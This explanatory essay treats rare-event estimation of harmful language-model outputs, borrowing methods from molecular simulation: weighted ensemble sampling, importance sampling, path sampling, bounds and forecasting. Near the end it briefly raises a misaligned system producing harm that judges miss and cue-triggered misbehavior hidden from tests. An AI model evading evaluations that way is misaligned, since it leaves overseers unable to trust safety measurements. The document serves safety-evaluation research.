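The evidence that a few coordinates can summarize one behavior is fairly good. *The Assistant Axis* shows that changing a single projection can greatly alter how often a model gives harmful answers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that small selections of neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. So a few coordinates can be enough to influence a behavior or detect many cases of it, but that doesn't mean they can predict every case. A summary that works on average may also miss rare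 outputs.

There is much less reason to expect a few coordinates to summarize everything a language model computes. In the three models Lu and colleagues studied, all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations. The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the responses. Chemists can average over the minor fluctuations they leave out of a protein's description, but averaging over this remaining variation would discard the answer to the user's question.

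A longer description made of readable parts might still cover the whole network, but it would also need to explain how the parts interact. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why this is hard even with a perfect set of features. The features must share a limited number of dimensions, which can create strong connections between features that never occur together in real text. Someone reading the weights like a computer program might mistake these connections for part of the mechanism.

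Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to describe whole networks in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses on near-term safety uses and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the urgency of safety work, so it is only weak evidence that a full description is impossible.

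Greenspan and colleagues propose scale-aware interpretability, a more systematic way to use several levels. It would borrow from renormalization, a set of methods in physics for removing fine detail step by step and tracking which quantities still matter at each coarser scale. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes already do something similar. A small one may have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. The program's central goal is to guarantee, or at least test, that the omitted details have little effect on the behavior of interest.

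Legoll and Lelièvre's error bound provides this kind of guarantee for a molecule. An equivalent for networks would first need a definition of scale. Distance is a natural choice for molecules because atoms mostly interact with their neighbors, but a network has no equally obvious measure of which parts are close together. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, including the length of text that a feature depends on, and leave open which, if any, matches how networks organize information.

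## Whether a summary could miss dangerous behaviour in a language model

A response that occurs once in a million samples adds almost nothing to an average, so a coordinate can describe most of a language model's behavior well and still miss that response. Such rare responses matter when many people use the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If one response in a million were harmful, that would make about 2,500 harmful responses a day, yet a tester who sampled 10,000 responses would have only a 1% chance of seeing at least one.

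Chemists face the same difficulty when they study a water molecule that splits once every 10 hours, and several groups have applied the chemists' methods to language models. These groups treat writing a response as a random process and estimate the probability that it ends in harm.

### The committor of a response

Let x be the prompt plus the response so far, and let ψ(x) be its prefix value function, here the probability that the finished response will be harmful. If the model picks token u next with probability p(u|x), then

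ψ(x) = Σ p(u|x) · ψ(xu)

where xu is the text with u added and the sum runs over every token the model could pick. For a finished response, ψ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. These are the committor's equation and boundary conditions, with harmless completions as state A and harmful ones as state B. The dynamics are Markovian as long as x includes all the text that the model can use. A summary of x carries no such guarantee.

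In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability of ever reaching a harmful state, assuming that a refusal is permanent. Suppose that after each sentence an undecided response has a 90% chance of staying undecided, a 9.99% chance of becoming a refusal and a 0.01% chance of becoming harmful. It stays undecided for ten sentences on average, so the probability of harm is 10 × 0.0001, or one in a thousand. The calculation underestimates the risk if a real model sometimes starts to refuse and then complies.

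Nobody can calculate ψ exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible responses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. Before the first token is generated, ψ is also the probability the researcher wants to know.

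Researchers therefore need a substitute coordinate, which can fail in the same way as a molecular one. Suppose a million partial responses all have the same low harm score, but one of them is certain to become harmful and the others never will. A committor histogram of a few hundred of them would almost certainly miss the harmful one and show a single narrow peak at zero.

### Harm that appears only with repetition

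*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five open models and used another model to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable token, its answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The number of answers also affected how the models ranked, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but not after 1,000 answers per request.

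Some of these answers may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. But if the judge makes such mistakes equally often for every model, the result for Olmo-3-7B limits false alarms to at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Path sampling on a model that writes children's stories

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied transition path sampling to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. Instead of harm, they asked how often it writes text that is hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability index:

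index = 4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43

The model always continued the same 16-token opening with 100 more tokens. As in a forward shooting move, the program cut the current story at a random point and let the model write a new ending. It accepted the new story with probability

min[1, e^(−λ(new index − old index))]

A negative λ favors difficult text. At λ = −1, the program accepts a story whose index is one point lower 37% of the time. The bias affects which finished stories the program keeps, not how the model chooses each token. Dorman and colleagues increased the bias toward difficult text in ten stages, did the same toward easy text, and combined the results with ordinary samples using a method similar to WHAM.

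Dorman and colleagues compared the result with about 4 million ordinary stories, which used roughly the same number of tokens. Many of the extreme values never appeared in the ordinary stories. Path sampling reached them, at probabilities orders of magnitude lower, and went well beyond the most difficult stories in the training data. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates at these extremes by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust them only to the right order of magnitude.

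The stories that scored as most difficult were not sophisticated writing. In one, a character's name breaks down into the syllable "ru", repeated more than 50 times. The formula counts this as difficult because adding a single 200-letter word to a 40-word text with four letters per word raises the index by more than 20 points. The model also gave such text a high probability, although nothing like it appears in the training stories. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model starts repeating itself when the text becomes unlike what it was trained on.

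Sampling the extremes of a coordinate can therefore uncover behavior that nobody thought to look for, and show what the coordinate actually measures. But it can also miss events. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events whose probabilities they had verified, it never produced one rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They say this is because successive responses differ only slightly, which makes it hard to reach an isolated group of responses. A walk among molecular paths can stay in one channel for the same reason.

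### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling also comes from molecular simulation, where Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to study how proteins bind. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only which partial responses the computer continues. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models as follows:

1. Start N copies of the prompt, called walkers, each with a weight of 1/N.
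2. Let the model add a few tokens to every walker.
3. Sort the walkers into bins according to a reaction coordinate.
4. Assign about the same number of walkers to every occupied bin. Fill each bin by drawing from the walkers already in it, with probability proportional to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the draws.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are nearly complete, then let the model finish them. The total weight of the harmful responses is the estimate.

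Suppose 98 of 100 walkers look ordinary and two look suspicious. After step 4, each bin has 50 walkers. An ordinary walker now has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and a suspicious one has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. Half the computation now goes to the suspicious text, but each walker there has much less weight than an ordinary one.

The estimate is correct on average for any choice of bins. If we resample a bin of total weight W into n walkers, a walker of weight w gets n·w/W copies on average, each of weight W/n, so its expected total weight is still w. Adding tokens doesn't change the average of ψ either, by the equation above. So the expected sum of weight times ψ stays at its starting value, which is the true probability.

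The coordinate affects only how much the estimate varies from run to run. Liu and colleagues derive this variance for a large number of walkers. One part of it is the spread of ψ within each bin, which a committor histogram measures. This part is zero if all the partial responses in a bin have the same chance of ending in harm.

### Testing coordinates on one rare event

Liu and colleagues tested several coordinates on TinyStories-33M, using a story opening about a girl who finds an old cabinet. The event they measured was a story that scored above a threshold on a toxicity classifier. Its probability, estimated from about a million stories drawn by ordinary sampling, was 1.24 in 100,000. They repeated each test with 40 random seeds and 14,336 samples per run. In the table, an efficiency of 2 means the method needs half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

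| Coordinate | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Error | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score of the text so far | 1.86 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 4 activations, averaged over tokens, then the score | 1.29 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 activations at the latest token, then the score | 1.19 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 1.01 |

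The random coordinate gives an unbiased estimate, but a researcher who used it once would probably conclude that the event never happens. The few runs that find the event overestimate its probability about elevenfold, which offsets the runs that miss it and makes the average correct. Ordinary sampling has the same weakness and would return zero in about 84% of runs of this size.

The toxicity score seldom returns zero, but its estimates vary so much that it needs 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling. An early fragment of a story rarely contains anything toxic, so the score is little help in choosing which fragments to copy. By the end, 97% of the samples were toxic, more than with any other coordinate in the table. Many of them probably descended from the same few fragments, so finding many harmful examples doesn't mean the estimate is accurate.

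Activations can carry information about where a response is heading before the text shows it. The two best coordinates therefore used activations at first and switched to the score at the eighth checkpoint.

The error column overstates how certain the difference is. The reference probability was estimated from about 13 toxic stories, so its uncertainty is about 28%, and the averages in the table have standard errors of at least 25%. The gap between 4% and 50% could be partly due to chance. The efficiencies are more informative, and the best in the table is only about twice that of ordinary sampling.

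Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three categories of harmful request, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%. Using activations followed by a harm score gave errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 32% to 61% for the score alone. These events are much more common, and each result comes from only five runs.

### When the definition of harm widens

Developers may decide later that responses they once accepted are harmful. Liu and colleagues simulated this by lowering the toxicity threshold after they had finished sampling, which raised the event's probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. They then estimated the new probability from the old samples.

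Two other methods, which targeted their sampling at the original event, estimated its probability to within 8%, but their estimates for the wider event, 11.3 and 12.1 in 100,000, were about 60% too low. Weighted ensemble runs that began with activations were accurate to within about 2%, and those that used the score alone were off by 14%.

A sampler aimed perfectly at the old definition of harm would produce only responses that meet it. Reweighting those responses cannot add the ones that are harmful only under the new definition, and a good result for the old definition does not show that they are missing.

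This was a fairly easy test for weighted ensemble sampling, because lowering a threshold adds milder cases of the same behavior. If the developers instead became concerned about leaks of private information, the estimate would still be unbiased. But a coordinate built for toxicity might be little better than random for leaks, and most runs could return an estimate of zero.

### Aiming the sampling at the tail

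Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

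Yang and colleagues used another form of importance sampling to study much rarer events. They tested it on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the altered model.

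Importance sampling can miss one kind of harmful response entirely and give no sign of the error. Suppose a harmful event has a probability of one in a million, split equally between two kinds of response. The altered model produces the first kind half the time, but the second kind only a tenth as often as the original model does. In 1,000 samples, about 500 will be of the first kind, all with the same small weight, and almost certainly none will be of the second. The estimate will look stable but be about half the true value. Yang and colleagues warn that you can't tell from the weights of the observed responses whether the sampling has missed others.

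### Bounds and forecasts

A formal bound avoids relying on an estimate that may have missed harmful responses. The standard Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of probabilities consistent with the number of harmful responses in a sample. If none of 10,000 responses is harmful, the 95% interval runs from zero to 0.00037. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the upper limit would mean more than 900,000 harmful responses.

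Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, raise the lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. Their program explores the tree of possible responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. This total cannot exceed the true probability, so it is a valid lower bound even if the search misses harmful branches. They assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful.

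With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. Its lower bound was zero, and its upper bounds were between 4% and 28%. The tree search gave lower bounds from zero to about one in a million. Lower bounds can prove that harm is possible but not that a model is safe, because the unexplored branches could contain far more harm.

Forecasting deals with a different source of risk, the variety of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad response for each of a few hundred prompts and extrapolate to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. They assume that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n, where Q(n) is the probability of a bad response to the riskiest of n prompts. For example, if Q is 10⁻⁸ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for 1,000, then −ln Q falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in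 prompts. Q would then be about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Across their tests of the riskiest prompt for misuse, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

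*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that accurate estimates for single prompts could serve as inputs to these forecasts. Angell and colleagues tried something similar, using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The predictions were good, but they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both parts, which makes prediction easier.

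### Untested prompts and undefined harms

The models in these studies are small, old or both. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3 and 3.5, and most of the others used open models with at most several billion parameters. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. In a long task, users' replies and the results of the model's actions also affect what happens next, so an estimate of ψ would have to include them.

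Apart from the forecasts, most of the results apply only to one exact prompt, and small changes in wording can alter them greatly. Angell and colleagues had 309 requests reworded in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in ten million to 28%. The forecasts cover many prompts but rely on future ones resembling those already tested. If a model misbehaves only in response to a particular cue, ψ could be almost zero for every test prompt and close to one for a prompt that nobody tried. Drawing more responses to the test prompts would not reveal this, just as a longer simulation of one molecular state may reveal nothing about a state behind a hidden barrier.

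All of these methods also need someone to define the harm in advance, through a classifier, a judge or a list of words. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful responses that the judge does not detect. An estimate could then be accurate by the judge's definition and still omit those responses. Dorman and colleagues found their endless "ru" because its readability index happened to be extreme. Strange text with an ordinary index would have been in the middle of the distribution, where they had no reason to look.
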